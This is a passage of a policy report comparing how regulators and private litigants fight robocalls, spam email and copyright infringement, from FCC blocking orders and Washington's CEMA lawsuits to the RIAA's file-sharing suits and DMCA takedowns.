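The FCC can also order the calls blocked. It notifies the provider of the suspected illegal traffic and gives it at least 14 days to investigate. If the provider doesn't act, the agency issues an initial finding, allows at least 14 more days, and then issues a final one. The companies immediately downstream must block all traffic from that provider starting 30 days later. The process takes at least 58 days if the provider ignores every letter.

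Belthrough, a small provider, ignored the notice and the initial finding. In March 2026 the FCC ordered its downstream carriers to block it within 30 days and removed it from the database, because it had certified under penalty of perjury that it would cooperate with investigations and then did not, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). The removal took effect within two business days, which made the blocking order almost redundant. In its July proposals, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the FCC asks whether the two deadlines should match.

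Regulators can also collect fines more easily from carriers than from callers. Lingo Telecom, which carried the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million and to check its customers' information more thoroughly. Steve Kramer, who arranged the calls, still had not paid his fine that December.

### The auto-warranty calls

From at least 2018, a network of companies phoned Americans with recorded messages that falsely claimed to sell car warranties. Two of its central figures, Roy Cox Jr. and Aaron Michael Jones, were under lifetime bans on telemarketing after lawsuits by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state of Texas. In three months of 2021, the network placed more than five billion calls to more than 500 million numbers, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2023). It used over a million different caller IDs.

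On 7 July 2022, the FCC (2022) attributed "upwards of eight billion robocalls" to the robocall network and authorised carriers to cut it off. The agency also sent cease-and-desist letters to eight providers that carried the calls. None had replied by 21 July, when the FCC ordered all US carriers to stop the traffic, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Orders Carriers to Stop Auto Warranty Scam Traffic*. Bloomberg's *‘I’m calling about your auto warranty’* (2022) reported that a carrier could instead explain to the agency how it was limiting the calls.

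The FCC says that the calls then fell by 99%, but doesn't give the dates or data behind the figure. YouMail found an 80% drop, according to Techdirt's *FCC, State Action Nets An Amazing 80% Reduction*. YouMail's chief executive said that calls from Cox and Jones had fallen to near zero while other groups were still placing warranty calls. Both figures could be right if the FCC's covers only the Cox and Jones operation and YouMail's covers all warranty calls.

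Blocking cannot be credited with the whole drop in calls, because Ohio's attorney general sued in the same month. Orrick InfoBytes' *FCC orders phone companies to block car warranty scammers* (2022) says the complaint, filed in federal court under the TCPA, accused 22 defendants of bombarding consumers with billions of calls. Techdirt attributes the drop to the lawsuit and the FCC attributes it to its order, but the timing does not separate their effects.

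Cox and Jones had carried on for years despite lifetime bans, so another complaint against them was unlikely to make them stop. But Ohio also sued internet phone companies that had carried the calls, and some carriers may have dropped the traffic for fear of being sued too. The most likely explanation is that the order and the lawsuit ended the calls by putting pressure on carriers. The fine did not end them, because the FCC imposed it in August 2023, a year after the calls had stopped. It came to $299,997,000, or about six cents for each of the five billion calls.

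The success also came late, after about four years of calls, and it barely changed the national total. At YouMail's usual annual rate, five billion calls in three months would be more than a third of all US robocalls in that period. If the operation had still been running at full speed in July 2022 and nobody had replaced it, the yearly total should have fallen sharply, but it stayed near 50 billion. Other callers may have filled the gap, the operation may have slowed before the order, or the FCC and YouMail may count calls differently.

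### Other signs of progress

The FCC (2024) also reports, again without a source, that student-loan scam calls fell 88% from one month to the next. A comparison between two months can't show whether the calls later returned.

The same announcement describes a gentler approach. In November 2023 the FCC and FTC sent warnings to seven gateway providers, the companies that bring foreign calls into the United States. The seven included large firms such as CenturyLink and Tata Communications. The Industry Traceback Group then saw a downward trend in traces leading to these providers, though the FCC published no numbers and says only that the trend "may be an indication" of less illegal traffic. A warning letter has more force with a firm that has a large lawful business to protect than with a company like Belthrough.

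Robocall complaints to the FTC peaked in fiscal 2017, fell steadily through fiscal 2024 and rose slightly in fiscal 2025. That year the agency received more than 2.6 million complaints under the do-not-call rules, mostly about robocalls. It attributes the decline to its own enforcement, including suits against internet phone companies and makers of dialling software. Since 2003 it has filed 173 do-not-call lawsuits and collected nearly $400 million, far more than one would expect from the FCC's record.

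But complaints are a weak measure of harm, since most people never complain to an agency. Complaints may also have fallen because phones now label and silence many suspicious calls, or because people have given up reporting the calls. YouMail's robocall totals have been roughly flat for the past five years, so the drop in complaints does not reflect a drop in calls.

Some of the harm may also have moved to text messages, which neither STIR/SHAKEN nor the database covers. The Congressional Research Service reports that automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. In 2025, impostor scammers reached people most often by text. Scammers can also get around defences built for mass dialling by making live calls to particular people. The Industry Traceback Group traced 1,408 such calls in 2024, up from 607 the year before, though it had also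 chosen to look for more.

### Providers that come back

A removed provider can try to return under a new name. In 2023 the FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. All three had the same staff, internet addresses and customers. The FCC also suspects that some operators file dummy entries in advance, so they can switch to a new company as soon as they lose the old one.

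More than a third of the providers that the Industry Traceback Group identified when tracing robocalls in 2024 were new to it, and it found 30 or more new ones a month in 2025. Most listed a US base. Fewer than 10% of traces ended abroad in 2025, compared with about half in 2020, but providers report their own country. State attorneys general have told the FCC that some apparently foreign companies don't identify themselves as foreign, so part of the decline may come from overseas operators setting up US companies.

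The FCC has removed more than 1,400 entries since January 2025 from a database that now holds over 11,000. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 providers, each of which had appeared in at least one trace. Most of the removals came later that month, when it removed 1,203 more providers for failing to update their entries. A company that misses a filing deadline may never have carried a scam call, so the total is a poor measure of how many scam carriers have been removed.

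Removed providers can return cheaply. The FCC has set a $100 filing fee, which had not taken effect by July 2026, and a base fine of $10,000 for false entries. A fine that size means little to a shell company with no assets, so pursuing carriers instead of callers can still leave regulators with a defendant that cannot pay. In July the agency proposed requiring a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the provider does not. Banks would have to vet each provider, the government could collect fines from the bank, and a removed company would need a new letter to return. The FCC is also considering bans on the people behind removed providers. Letters of credit would cost honest start-ups money too, and the agency asks whether to exempt companies that have operated for three years.

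In November 2026, 49 attorneys general asked the FCC to check every entry in its Robocall Mitigation Database before the provider can send calls, require evidence of solvency, and publish the past entries of removed companies, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Their own campaign has moved slowly. They warned 37 small providers in August 2025, and it took until late October 2026 for the FCC to order six of them to fix their entries or face removal.

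In *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database; CORES Registration System* (2026), the FCC estimates 75 minutes of work per filing. Checking all 11,000 filings would take 13,750 hours, or nearly seven people working full-time for a year, and providers must now recertify every year. The $100 fee roughly matches the cost of each review, but it goes to the Treasury, so the FCC cannot spend it on reviewers.

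### Lawful callers who lose service

Removal cuts off all of a provider's customers, including those who have done nothing wrong. After the FCC removed the 1,203 companies in August 2025, it received a "large influx" of requests to return. To limit disruption, it provisionally reinstated companies that asked and had tried to correct their entries. It described these events in *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026), an order of 2 September that removed 14 of the reinstated companies again. Those 14 had received at least five notices since March 2024.

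Their customers had no such protection, because only the provider gets notice and a chance to respond. Suppose a clinic buys its phone service from a company that loses its listing. Within two business days, other carriers must refuse the clinic's appointment reminders, though they must still connect its calls to 911. The FCC proposes to make providers tell their customers about a removal, and the attorneys general also want downstream carriers to be free to warn them. A warning would help the clinic find another phone company, but it would not compensate the clinic for missed calls or let it contest the removal.

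Unsigned calls raise a milder version of the same problem. Carriers are more likely to block them or label them as spam, so a lawful business can lose calls because its phone company uses old equipment.

The FCC also proposes to cut the response period for willful violations from ten days to five, and asks whether it should be able to remove the worst providers without giving them a chance to respond first. At its 2021 pace, the auto-warranty operation would make more than 250 million calls in five days, but a provider could also use that time to correct a mistake before its customers lose service.

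## Spam email: weak rights to sue and stronger technical barriers

A person who gets an illegal robocall can sue the caller for $500, but Congress chose not to give people who get illegal spam email a federal claim against the sender. It made that choice in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, when it estimated that spam made up over half of all email. Email is a useful comparison with the phone network because recipients have had little power to sue for two decades, and the companies that carry email have done most of the work of stopping spam.

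### What the CAN-SPAM Act allows

The act lets a business email strangers without their consent until they ask it to stop. Every commercial email must carry accurate sender information, a non-deceptive subject line, a postal address and a working way to unsubscribe. The sender has ten business days to honor an unsubscribe request.

Congress also considered an email version of the Do Not Call list. The U.S. Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2021) still has a section on a "Do-Not-E-Mail registry", but in 2004 the FTC advised against building one because spammers could have used it as a list of working addresses.

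The FTC enforces CAN-SPAM much as it enforces its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. State attorneys general can also sue, but not while a federal agency has a case pending against the same defendant for the same conduct, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7706*. Among private parties, only internet access providers harmed by the spam can sue. Under the U.S. Code, each unlawful message sent over a provider's network is a separate violation, with damages of up to $100 if the sender information was false and up to $25 otherwise. Total damages are capped at $1 million, except for violations involving false sender information.

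The act also overrides state laws on commercial email, except where they ban falsity or deception. In September 2003, California had passed a much stronger law that required consent and let recipients sue for $1,000 an email. CAN-SPAM took effect on 1 January 2004, the same day as the California law, and displaced that law's consent rule. Californians can still sue over deceptive emails.

For a 2005 report to Congress, the FTC interviewed scores of marketers, technologists and consumer advocates and required nine internet providers to supply information. It credited the CAN-SPAM Act with spreading good practice among legitimate marketers, who were willing to obey it, and with giving enforcers and providers another tool against spammers.

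### Gordon v. Virtumundo

James Gordon ran a website that provided email addresses to himself, friends and relatives. He signed the addresses up for 100 to 150 mailing lists and then sued companies that emailed them, according to Hogan Lovells' *Ninth Circuit Rules on CAN-SPAM Standing Requirements*. JURIST's *Ninth Circuit rejects private anti-spam suit* (2009) reported that he wanted $10 million from one marketer, Virtumundo.

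*Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009) was the Ninth Circuit's first full treatment of who can sue under the CAN-SPAM Act. The court held that Gordon, who had sought out the emails, was not a provider of internet access and that the emails had not "adversely affected" him in the sense the act requires. A provider has to show harm to its service, such as network crashes or higher equipment costs, beyond the ordinary nuisance of handling spam.

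The judges declined to define "provider." In *An End to Spam Litigation Factories?*, the law professor Eric Goldman found no specific reason why Gordon failed to qualify as a provider while Verizon and GoDaddy, the companies that served him, might. Goldman concluded that the court was rejecting a manufactured claim. *Death of the Spam Wrangler* (Lim, 2010) likewise reads the decision as a strict interpretation that kept professional litigants out.

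Gordon is an unsympathetic plaintiff, but the ruling also makes it hard for small providers with genuine complaints to sue. The companies that clearly qualify to sue are large, and a filter usually costs them less than a lawsuit.

Even when large companies identified and sued spammers, they won judgments that the spammers could not pay. Facebook won $873 million against Adam Guerbuez in 2008 and $711 million against Sanford Wallace in 2009. Wallace had already filed for bankruptcy, and Facebook said it did not expect to receive most of the award. He was sentenced to two and a half years in prison in a criminal case in 2016.

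### Washington's $500 subject lines

Washington State passed its Commercial Electronic Mail Act (CEMA) in 1998, when many people paid for internet access by the minute, so downloading spam cost them money. The act bans false or misleading information in the subject line of a commercial email. It was little used until a dispute over clothing discounts.

In *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court considered emails that promised offers for "today only" or "three days only", which Old Navy allegedly then extended. Old Navy argued that the act covers only subject lines that hide the fact that an email is an advertisement. The court held that any false or misleading information in a subject line breaks the law, that a recipient can collect $500 without proving a loss, and that receiving the email is the injury. Old Navy objected that the same false statement in the body of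 the email would bring only actual damages under the state's general consumer law. The court answered that the legislature had chosen to focus on what people see before they decide whether to open a message.

Before June 2025, only eight CEMA suits had affected retailers, according to a state Senate report quoted in Seyfarth's *An Amendment to Washington's Commercial Electronic Mail Act (CEMA)* (2026). Kelley Drye's *Update on the Wave of CEMA Lawsuits (February 2026)* (2026) counted more than 60 suits since *Brown*. Seyfarth counted about 115 by mid-April, and Morgan Lewis' *Washington Legislature Narrows State Anti-Spam Law After Retail Litigation Surge* (2026) reported nearly 200 by late June. All three law firms advise businesses, and they may count differently.

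A retailer that sent 20 misleading emails to each of 10,000 residents could face claims for $100 million, in an example from DLA Piper (2026). Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), writing for a firm that defends retailers, say in *CEMA-ingly Endless Litigation* that exposure often exceeds $1 billion a case, and they complain that plaintiffs do not claim to have read the emails. Morgan Lewis notes that no court has conclusively decided whether a plaintiff can collect $500 for every email to every recipient.

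Settlements are much smaller. Costco agreed to pay $14 million over emails that allegedly announced the last day of a members' sale that was going to continue, and a judge approved the deal in October 2026. Costco denies wrongdoing, KIRO 7's *Costco to pay Washington shoppers $14M to settle email lawsuit* (2026) reports. Of the roughly three million shoppers who received notices, 313,275 filed valid claims by the deadline, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Costco to pay Washington state shoppers $14M to settle lawsuit* (2026).

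The lawyers said they would ask for up to $4.62 million. After that and smaller deductions, about $9.36 million would remain, according to *Costco $14M Washington Email Settlement* (Levine, 2026). Each claimant would get about $30 for emails sent over five years. Roughly nine in ten of the people notified would get nothing because they did not claim. At the statutory $500 each, a single misleading email to three million people would cost $1.5 billion, and Costco settled for less than 1% of that.

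Companies do seem to respond, though. Seyfarth tells its clients to review subject lines before sending them and to make sure that time-limited offers end on schedule. The law requires this, and no regulator had to order it. The deception was real but mild, and the senders were firms whose customers could unsubscribe. Nobody in the Costco case needed to trace a sender, and Costco's mailing list identified the likely class members.

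### Lawmakers and federal judges push back

Washington's legislature reacted quickly, passing *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2274* (2026) by 86 votes to 11 in the House and 43 to 5 in the Senate. The bill cuts damages from $500 to $100, or actual damages if they are greater, and makes senders liable only if they knew, or the circumstances implied that they knew, that the subject line was false or misleading. A shop that extends a sale because of an unexpected change in its plans now has a defence.

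The amendment covers every suit filed on or after 11 June 2026, even over an older email, while suits already under way keep the $500 rate. Law firms' description of it as not retroactive is therefore only partly right. The change gave plaintiffs' lawyers a reason to file before the deadline, and Seyfarth reported in April that they were racing to do so. Morgan Lewis calculates that, even at the lower rate, one email to half a million residents could create $50 million in liability, and says many legislators want to return to the subject.

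Retailers have had less success arguing that CAN-SPAM overrides the state law. CAN-SPAM has an exception for state laws against deception, but Morgan Lewis' *Emerging Digital Marketing Risks* (2026) explains that the Fourth and Ninth Circuits have read it to allow only claims that resemble traditional fraud. Gordon's claims under CEMA failed in 2009, but they fell under the part of the act on sender information. Inside Class Actions' *District Courts Appear Skeptical of CAN-SPAM Preemption and Constitutional Challenges to CEMA* (2026) reports that district judges have largely refused to extend the ruling to subject lines, including the judge in the Western District of Washington's *Harrison Ma v. Nike Inc* (2026).

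Standing has been a more useful defence. In *Montes v. Catalyst Brands* (December 2025), a federal judge applied *TransUnion* and held that a CEMA plaintiff had not alleged a concrete injury, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington's Courts and Legislature Are Pushing Back Against The Surge*. Inside Privacy's *Washington Anti-Spam Law Decision Addresses Article III Standing in CEMA Cases* describes a contrary ruling, which suggests that the violation alone could be enough for standing. *Montes* is on appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and federal judges have paused many similar cases until it rules, including suits against Home Depot and Bed Bath & Beyond.

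If the retailers win on standing, the suits may simply move to state court. One Seattle federal judge sent suits against Macy's and Audible back to state court, according to Law360's *Home Depot, Keurig Spam Suits Paused For 9th Circ. Ruling*. The Washington Supreme Court's view that receiving the email is itself the injury applies there. Law360's *Nike Loses Bid To End Suit Over Misleading Email Promos* reported that a state judge refused in October 2026 to dismiss a suit against Nike over email subject lines. Plaintiffs' firms are also turning to the laws of California, Florida, Indiana and Maryland. More than 35 states have similar or identical statutes, according to Akerman's *Misleading Email Subject Lines Can Lead to Substantial Liability*.

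### Canada's suspended right to sue

Canada's anti-spam law (CASL) is stricter than CAN-SPAM. Since July 2014 it has banned commercial messages sent without the recipient's consent. Parliament also included a private right of action, due to start on 1 July 2017, that would have let anyone affected sue organisations and their directors. Plaintiffs could have claimed actual losses plus statutory damages, which might have reached C$1 million a day, and experts expected class actions, according to Mondaq.

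The Canadian government suspended CASL's private right of action on 2 June 2017, four weeks before it was due to start. It was responding to "broad-based concerns" from businesses, charities and non-profit groups, and it promised a parliamentary review (BCLI, *Federal government suspends coming-into-force of CASL's private right of action*). In the order's explanatory note, it gave "legal certainty" as the reason (Mondaq, *AntiSpam Private Right Of Action Suspended*). Kratz, Gittens and Harrison (2017) noted in *Relief as Private Right of Action Suspended Under Canada's Anti-Spam Law (CASL)* that the delay had no end date. Washington's experience after *Brown* suggests that the businesses had reason to worry, since their estimates of liability also multiplied damages per message by the number of messages.

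| Law | Who can sue privately | Damages per email | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM (US) | Internet access providers | Up to $25 or $100 | Proof of harm to the provider |
| Washington, suits before 11 June 2026 | Recipients | $500 | None on the total |
| Washington, suits since then | Recipients | $100 | Sender's knowledge |
| California | Recipients and providers | Up to $1,000 | $1 million per incident |
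| Canada | Nobody, since the suspension | Up to C$200 planned | C$1 million a day planned |

Enforcement in Canada therefore rests with public bodies, mainly the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC). It can impose penalties of up to C$1 million on individuals and C$10 million on businesses, according to Shibley Righton's *Government suspends CASL private right of action*. Its first big penalty, in 2015, was C$1.1 million against Compu-Finder, a training company that had emailed businesses without consent. The CRTC reduced the penalty to C$200,000 in October 2017. Compu-Finder challenged the law as unconstitutional, but the Federal Court of Appeal upheld it in 2020.

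The security firm Cloudmark reported that spam from Canada fell 37% after the law took effect, three years before anyone could have sued. It also found that Canadians were receiving 29% less email of all kinds, so lawful senders had probably cut back too.

### What a spam campaign earns

People can sue retailers over subject lines because retailers put their names on their emails. Sellers of counterfeit pills do not, and the profit on each message matters more to them than damages. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured that profit from inside a working spam operation.

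The spam came from Storm, a *botnet*, or network of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Storm passed its instructions through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran some of those machines. They altered the links in the spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the online pharmacy. The copy recorded attempts to order, then showed an error message without taking card details.

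Over 26 days, Storm tried to send about 348 million pharmacy emails through those machines. Recipients' mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million emails. The orders came to $2,731.88.

That is less than $8 of revenue per million emails. A single $500 award would wipe out the revenue from about 64 million emails, compared with 25,000 calls in the voice-cloning example. But somebody would have to find the botnet's operator and collect the money. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet, and they estimated the whole pharmacy campaign would bring in about $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously.

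The margins were thin. Spammers for hire reportedly charged around $80 per million emails, and at that rate this campaign would have cost about ten times its revenue. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably sending the spam for their own profit, and that new defences could hurt them. A filter that halves the number of messages reaching people also halves revenue, without reducing the cost of sending.

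### Hosts, courts and banks

Until November 2008, the operators of several large botnets controlled them from computers at McColo, a hosting company in California. The two companies that connected McColo to the internet then cut it off, without any court ruling, after the reporter Brian Krebs presented them with evidence about it. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds or more almost overnight. By late March 2009 it was back at about its old level, according to Google's email security service, because the operators had moved their control machines or built new botnets.

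Microsoft used a lawsuit to do something similar in 2011. It sued the unknown operators of the Rustock botnet and obtained an order to seize control servers from hosting companies in several US cities. Rustock, which could send 30 billion spam emails a day, stopped sending them. Microsoft did not need to identify the defendants or collect damages, since it wanted their equipment. An ordinary recipient could not have brought this case, because it required a large company whose engineers could map the network, as well as a court with power over the hosts.

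Payment processing offered a better place to intervene. To find out which part of the spam business was hardest to replace, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, followed links from nearly a billion spam-advertised web addresses and placed more than 100 test orders for drugs, replica watches and software. Spammers can buy a new domain name within minutes and rent a server in another country, but they had more trouble getting a bank to process card payments for counterfeit pills. Three banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

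*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea over two years. A brand owner buys a counterfeit product, identifies the seller's bank from the card transaction and complains to Visa or Mastercard, which can penalise the bank until it closes the account. Sellers could open new accounts, but persistent complaints made that slow and costly. One seller complained on an industry forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm", and some gave up.

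Sellers also adapted by screening out orders that looked like test purchases, and some relied less on cards. Payment pressure protects only some people. It worked because drug companies and software makers had trademarks to defend and a reason to keep paying for test purchases, and because the sellers needed ordinary card payments. Fraudsters who ask for bank transfers, gift cards or cryptocurrency avoid this pressure, though banks may still have to refund some of their victims.

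### Filters and authenticated senders

Under the U.S. Code, CAN-SPAM does not affect whether an internet provider may refuse to carry or store certain kinds of email. An email company can therefore block lawful messages as well as unlawful ones, without proving that the sender broke any rule. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day, but outsiders cannot check how many wanted emails its filters block.

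Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have also required bulk senders to prove who they are, using three systems that resemble the call-signing standard for phones. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send email for a domain, DKIM is a digital signature on each message, and DMARC sets out what the receiving company should do with a message that fails the checks. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses must use all three, offer one-click unsubscribing for marketing emails and keep their spam complaint rate below 0.3%. Microsoft adopted similar authentication rules for its consumer email services in May 2025.

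Google reported that the rules cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 65%, with 265 billion fewer sent in 2024. Those figures don't measure the change in spam, because a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate it correctly. The rules make it easier to hold a domain responsible for complaints about its messages and harder for a spammer to send email using a bank's domain.

The complaint limit works something like a class action. A recipient who clicks "report spam" does not need to identify the sender, prove a loss or hire a lawyer, and a sender that draws three complaints per thousand messages can lose access to Gmail. But the recipient receives no money, and a business that Google blocks by mistake cannot appeal to a judge.

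### AI-written spam

In *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) looked for AI-written text in malicious emails that the security firm Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They trained their detector on messages sent before ChatGPT's release, since they could assume people had written those. By April 2025, AI had written about 51% of the spam but only 14% of *business email compromise* messages, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

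The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, but were no more urgent in tone than the others. The researchers concluded that spammers were mainly using AI to polish their English and try out different wordings.

The sample includes only emails that Barracuda caught, so it cannot show how much AI-written spam gets through. It does show that AI rewording does not always get spam past filters. Filters also weigh the sending domain, its history, the links and earlier recipients' complaints, none of which better writing changes. Google uses AI for defence too, and said in late 2024 that a new language model helped Gmail block 20% more spam.

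Targeted fraud is the harder case. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers. The AI researched each person online and wrote a personal message without human help. About 54% of its recipients clicked the link, the same rate as for human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. The study tested persuasion, not whether the emails would pass a filter, and a click does not always lead to a loss.

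Storm needed about 33,000 emails to bring one visitor to its site. Someone who can get a click from half their messages can send far fewer, stay well under 5,000 a day and give filters little repetition to detect. Messages sent from a hijacked account at a real company will also pass the authentication checks.

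## Copyright: lawsuits against file sharers, takedown notices and automatic matching

Copyright owners have stronger legal remedies than people who receive robocalls or spam. Under US law they can sue anyone who copies or distributes their work without permission and collect statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Many owners are large companies with lawyers on staff and a financial reason to sue. Home internet access created tens of millions of possible defendants. Owners tried suing individuals, moved on to sending notices to online companies, and on YouTube now rely mostly on software that finds copies and acts on them automatically.

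### Suing people who shared songs

The record industry first sued the makers of file-sharing software, starting with Napster in December 1999. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2008), a digital rights group that opposed the lawsuits, recounts that the industry won most of these cases but users kept moving to new networks.

In 2003 the industry's trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), began pursuing individual users. Its investigators ran the same software, looked for people offering its members' songs, and recorded their IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Only an internet provider can match an IP address to a customer. At first the RIAA used a provision in copyright law that let it subpoena names from providers without suing anyone, and it issued more than 1,500 of these subpoenas in August and September. On 8 September it announced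 its first 261 lawsuits. One defendant was a 12-year-old girl in public housing in New York, who paid $2,000 and apologised publicly.

That December a federal appeals court ruled that the provision did not cover files on people's own computers. The record companies then sued unnamed "John Does" and asked judges to order providers to identify them. Even with this extra step, they filed 5,460 suits in 2004, and their total passed 16,000 by the end of 2005.

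By 2008 the RIAA had sued about 35,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Music industry stops suing song swappers*. Nearly all of them settled, for around $3,500 on average, because fighting would have cost more, which gave innocent people a reason to pay too. An IP address identifies the internet subscriber, who may not have shared anything. The RIAA sued a grandmother over a program that did not run on her Macintosh, and a West Virginia woman who had died months earlier. Both suits failed, but EFF points out that nobody knows how many other people settled claims they could have beaten.

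Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a single mother from Minnesota, was the first person sued for file sharing to take her case to a jury. Record companies accused her of sharing 24 songs, and the case went through three trials.

| Decision | Damages | Per song |
|---|---|---|
| First jury, 2007 | $222,000 | $9,250 |
| Second jury, 2009 | $1.92 million | $80,000 |
| Judge's reduction, 2010 | $54,000 | $2,250 |
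| Third jury, 2010 | $1.5 million | $62,500 |
| Judge's reduction, 2011 | $54,000 | $2,250 |
| Appeals court, 2012 | $222,000 | $9,250 |

The trial judge in *Capitol Records v. Thomas-Rasset* threw out the first verdict because he had wrongly told jurors that putting songs in a shared folder was enough to infringe copyright, even if nobody downloaded them. He also urged Congress to lower the damages for people who share without a commercial motive. After the third trial, he held that damages above $54,000 would be unconstitutional. The Eighth Circuit disagreed in 2012 and restored the first jury's figure. Each song sold for about a dollar, and Thomas-Rasset said she had no money to pay.

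### What the suits did to file sharing

The industry had nearly everything a private enforcer needs. It could find violators, sue them in US courts, prove infringement from its own records and collect a few thousand dollars from most of those it sued. But it could reach only a small share of file sharers. If 20 million Americans shared files during those five years, about one in 570 faced a suit. At $3,500 per suit, the average file sharer's expected cost was about $6. The *h*/*p* formula justifies damages far above a song's price when so few infringers pay, but even a jury award of $9,250 a song does little to deter people who expect never to be sued.

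Fear of the suits still seems to have reduced downloading at first. In telephone surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of US internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% that November and December. It had risen to 18% by February 2004. The real drop may have been smaller, since people who had just read about the lawsuits had a reason to lie to interviewers.

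For *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (2006), Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues observed the online sharing of more than 2,000 people. Heavy and light sharers reacted differently to legal threats. Sharing fell overall, but plenty of music remained available on the networks. A downloader needs only one person to offer a song, so a network can lose many contributors and remain useful.

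The longer-run evidence is weaker. The RIAA called the suits a strong deterrent and said they had kept illegal sharing in check while legal sales grew. Fred von Lohmann, an EFF lawyer, replied in Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008) that file sharing had undisputedly grown throughout the campaign. He accepted that the suits had deterred some people, perhaps by pushing them to swap music privately with friends. Both could be right, since sharing might have grown faster without the suits. Sales of digital tracks passed one billion in 2008, up 28% in a year, but convenient legal shops could have produced that rise without any lawsuits.

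The RIAA stopped filing new suits in August 2008 and announced the change that December. Its legal costs had exceeded its income from settlements. It had agreed with several internet providers that they would warn customers and cut off those who ignored repeated warnings. Within months the RIAA had sent more notices than in five years of litigation. Its chairman, Mitch Bainwol, told the Los Angeles Times, "It's much easier to send notices than it is to file lawsuits."

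### Strike 3 and the bulk lawsuit

One company has since made suing individuals into a lasting business. Strike 3 Holdings produces pornographic films and monitors BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users can see one another's IP addresses. It sues the unnamed person behind an address, subpoenas the internet provider for the customer's name, and usually settles for a few thousand dollars. It filed a record 4,088 federal lawsuits in 2025 and has filed more than 20,000 since 2017, according to *Strike 3's Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025*, an article on the piracy news site TorrentFreak. TorrentFreak says the company accounts for more than half of all US copyright suits in recent years.

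Other court data fit that claim. Plaintiffs filed 268 federal copyright cases in February 2020 and 720 in February 2025. Law Street Media's *IP Litigation Steadily Increases Since Pandemic, Analytics Show* names Strike 3 as one cause of the rise. Strike 3 filed an average of about 340 suits a month in 2025.

Nobody outside Strike 3 knows its profits, but its costs per case are low. A federal filing fee is $405, the complaints are nearly identical, and the company had closed 68% of its 2025 cases by the end of that year. The RIAA collected similar sums per person and lost money. Embarrassment may give Strike 3 an advantage, since a defendant who settles early can keep their name out of a public case about pornography. Strike 3 can also drop any case that looks expensive, whereas the RIAA needed to look determined to deter other people.

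Some defendants win. TorrentFreak's *'Copyright Troll' Has Already Filed Over 1,000 Piracy Lawsuits This Year* reports that a retired police officer in his seventies accused Strike 3 of extortion through sham litigation and obtained $47,777 in fees and costs. That equals perhaps ten to twenty settlements at a few thousand dollars each, a loss Strike 3 can absorb because it files thousands of cases a year.

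These suits make money for the copyright owner, unlike the RIAA's, but there is little sign that they reduce piracy. Settlements are confidential, so other file sharers rarely hear of them. Strike 3 would have fewer people to sue if it had deterred most infringers, but it has filed more suits almost every year since 2020.

### Notice and takedown under section 512

Bainwol's alternative to lawsuits was based on a procedure that Congress created in 1998. Section 512 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), gives online companies a *safe harbor*, or protection from damages for infringement by their users. To keep it, a company must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and a host or search engine must also act on notices from copyright owners. The notice requirement is called *notice and takedown*: a platform must remove the material a victim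 reports or lose its legal protection. Congress adopted the same approach for intimate images in 2025.

The owner's notice identifies the work, gives the location of the copy, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the person who posted it. That person can send a *counter-notice*, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host must then restore the material in 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues first. A judge becomes involved only if the poster sends a counter-notice and the owner then sues.

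Sending a counter-notice is riskier than sending a takedown notice. The person who sends a counter-notice swears that the removal was wrong and gives an opponent their name and address, while the sender of the original notice swears only to having authority to act for the owner. Search engines don't have to offer a counter-notice procedure, because the rule covers only material that a host stores for its customers.

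Section 512 allows a lawsuit against anyone who knowingly makes a materially false claim of infringement. In 2007, Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. Universal, which managed the song's rights, sent a notice, and YouTube took the video down. Lenz got it restored with a counter-notice and sued Universal under this provision.

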